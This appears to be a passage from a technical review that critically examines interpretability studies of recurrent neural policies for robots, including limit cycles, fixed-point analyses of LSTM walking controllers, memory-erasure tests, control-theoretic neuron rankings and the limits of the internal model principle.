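Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, found such patterns in policies for mazes and video games. They had each policy repeat the same task, returning it to the start after each attempt without clearing its memory. After a few attempts, the policy's hidden state settled into a loop, and it returned to the loop when disturbed. In their examples, two runs that differed by a tiny disturbance converged in trained networks and diverged in untrained ones. They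 attribute the loops to the resets, because each attempt produces nearly the same observations and this regular input drives the network into a matching cycle. The loops are therefore limit cycles of the policy and its environment together, and they don't show that the network can produce a cycle on its own.

Single neurons can be misleading in the same way. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) fitted decision trees that predict each neuron's activity from the robot's state. In a simulated runner, one neuron followed the phases of the stride, and another peaked when the robot was in danger of falling. Such neurons could help warn of a fall. But a neuron can follow the stride simply because the sensor readings do, and the trees do not describe how the network chooses its movements.

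Removing the inputs is a better test. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) set the sensor readings to zero for an LSTM that controls a simulated four-legged walking robot. The network's activity spiralled towards one of two stable fixed points and stopped. A third, unstable fixed point lay between them. The network has no self-sustaining rhythm when its sensor readings are zero, so its walking rhythm seems to come from the feedback loop between network and body.

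Rush and colleagues also pushed the hidden state while the robot walked. Pushing it along its direction of motion shifted the timing of the stride, while pushing at right angles to that direction had almost no effect. A second LSTM, trained with a shorter span of history, recovered less well from shoves. It had seven fixed points, and it stepped on the spot when told to stand still. The comparison used only one network of each kind, so it is weak evidence that extra fixed points make a controller fragile.

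#### A possible rhythm generator

The best candidate for a learned oscillator is in the Mini Pupper 2, a four-legged robot that costs $300. Its cheap motors respond 76 milliseconds late. Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, trained several kinds of network in simulation with this delay. Only an LSTM learned to walk without a specially staged programme of training. They conclude that it learned a central pattern generator, the kind of circuit that lets an animal's spinal cord produce a walking rhythm without signals from the limbs. They compared it with a network that has no memory:

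| Test | LSTM | Network without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Step frequency as joint signals arrive up to 320 ms later | 5.3 Hz throughout | 6.6 to 7.5 Hz |
| Size of thigh commands at the longest delay | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Correlation with the normal gait when joint signals are zero | 0.826 | 0.698 |

The delay test is weaker evidence than it appears, because the delayed signals still carry the rhythm. The test shows that the LSTM tolerates badly timed signals, but not that it can work without them. Setting the joint signals to zero is a more demanding test, but it left 24 of the 60 inputs in place, including the body's velocity and the network's own previous commands, which also vary with the stride. These inputs probably carry much of the rhythm, because the network without memory cannot generate one internally, yet it kept much of its normal gait without the joint signals.

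The real robot then walked in every direction it was told to, at 2.8 steps per second, without any readings from its joints. Weddington and colleagues call this open-loop, but the policy still received feedback. A second network predicted the joint positions from the policy's commands and fed the predictions back to the policy, while real sensors supplied the body's rotation and tilt. The policy therefore doesn't need real joint readings to walk, but the run doesn't show that the LSTM produces the rhythm alone, since the policy and the predictor could be sustaining it together.

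The change in step frequency suggests that computation sets the rhythm, rather than the mechanics of the legs. The policy ran half as often on the robot as in simulation, and the step frequency also fell by about half, as it should if each stride takes a fixed number of updates. Testing whether the LSTM oscillates by itself would require holding all 60 inputs constant and checking whether its hidden state keeps cycling. Weddington and colleagues do not report this test.

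#### What erasing the memory shows

Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, erased a controller's memory instead of its inputs. The controller makes a simulated humanoid robot walk, and its 3,609 recurrent units have labels taken from a map of a fly's nervous system. With its memory intact, it completed 19 of 21 test walks. When Guan and colleagues reset the units to zero before every step, it completed none, and every run ended within 1.3 seconds.

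The memory is necessary, but this doesn't show whether it holds an estimate, a rhythm or something else. At each step, a unit keeps part of its old value and adds between 15% and 71% of a new one. With a steady input and no influence from other units, it builds up to its full value over several steps, but resetting it keeps it at the first fraction. The resets therefore also weaken the commands to the joints, which might be enough to make the robot fall.

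Guan and colleagues got a clearer result for the part of the network that processes depth images. They changed its input in 252 recorded states, and the actions did not change. The output of this part had been exactly zero throughout the walks. In these tests the robot walked using only its body sensors, its commands and its memory, although a diagram of the network's design would suggest that it uses depth to place its feet.

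### Control theory applied to ordinary networks

Control theory also has ways to rank a system's internal variables. Controllability measures how strongly the input can move a variable, and observability measures how strongly the variable affects the output. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) applies these measures to networks without recurrence. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around one input, then multiplies the controllability and observability matrices to find the directions of activity that matter most.

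Moon tried the method on two networks, one with four hidden neurons and one with six. In the larger network, the main direction's score fell from 0.198 to 0.060 between two inputs, so the ranking describes the network's behaviour near one input and not its algorithm. A more basic flaw is that the method counts only a neuron's direct connection to the output, so every neuron in the first hidden layer has an observability of zero, although the whole output depends on that layer. In a network with a single input and a single output, the strongest direction then depends only on how much each neuron responds to the input, and even a complete change to the output weights would not alter the ranking.

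The networks also lack memory and feedback, the features that control theory is most useful for analyzing. Moon presents the work as a starting point and proposes extending it to networks that change over time. For now, the joint eigenvalues that Ger and Barak tracked are a more useful tool from control theory, because they describe the feedback loop itself.

### What the internal model principle guarantees

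*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes the internal model principle of control theory as the claim that, under suitable conditions, a controller can perfectly cancel a class of disturbances only if it contains a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. A steady wind is the simplest case. Its strength stays the same from one step to the next, and the integral in a PID controller follows the same rule when the error is zero. To cancel a gust that rises and falls as a sine wave, the controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency.

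In a second experiment, Ger and Barak trained a network to follow a target whose motion combined several sine waves. The network learned the slow waves first, and as it learned each new frequency, the eigenvalues of its recurrent weights changed in a way specific to that frequency. One would expect this from the principle, although the evidence is correlational.

The guarantee itself is narrow. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out four assumptions behind a general version of it:

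1. The environment produces disturbances on its own, and the controller observes the full state of the machine it controls.
2. The whole system always reaches its target states eventually and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller's state changes in a way that no longer depends on what it observes.
4. Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the machine and controller.

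Under the first three assumptions, the controller models the whole system, including itself. Adding the fourth makes the controller a model of the environment. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to justify in practice. The third fails whenever a controller has to keep correcting for noise, as nearly every robot does.

"Model" also has a weak meaning here. It means only that each state of the system maps to a state of the controller, and that this mapping still holds after both move forward a step. Baltieri and colleagues point out that the mapping is part of an outside description of the system, not a mechanism inside the controller. A researcher therefore cannot use the principle to decide which neurons to examine.

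The model may even be trivial. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a theorem with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) notes that they proved this only for regulators that are not needlessly complex. The paper proves a version that covers every good regulator but allows the model to be trivial. For instance, a ball in a bowl settles at the bottom without help, so a controller that does nothing regulates it perfectly. This controller has only one state, and mapping every state of the ball to that state meets the definition of a model.

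A controller that regulates very well but not perfectly need not contain even the copy that the principle requires. Suppose a steady wind adds a constant acceleration d to the mass in x″ = u. The law u = −100x − 20x′ has no memory, so it cannot contain an integrator, but it brings the mass to rest at x = d/100. If measurements are accurate to only a few per cent of d, a researcher could not distinguish this offset from zero, and might search the network for an internal model that isn't there.
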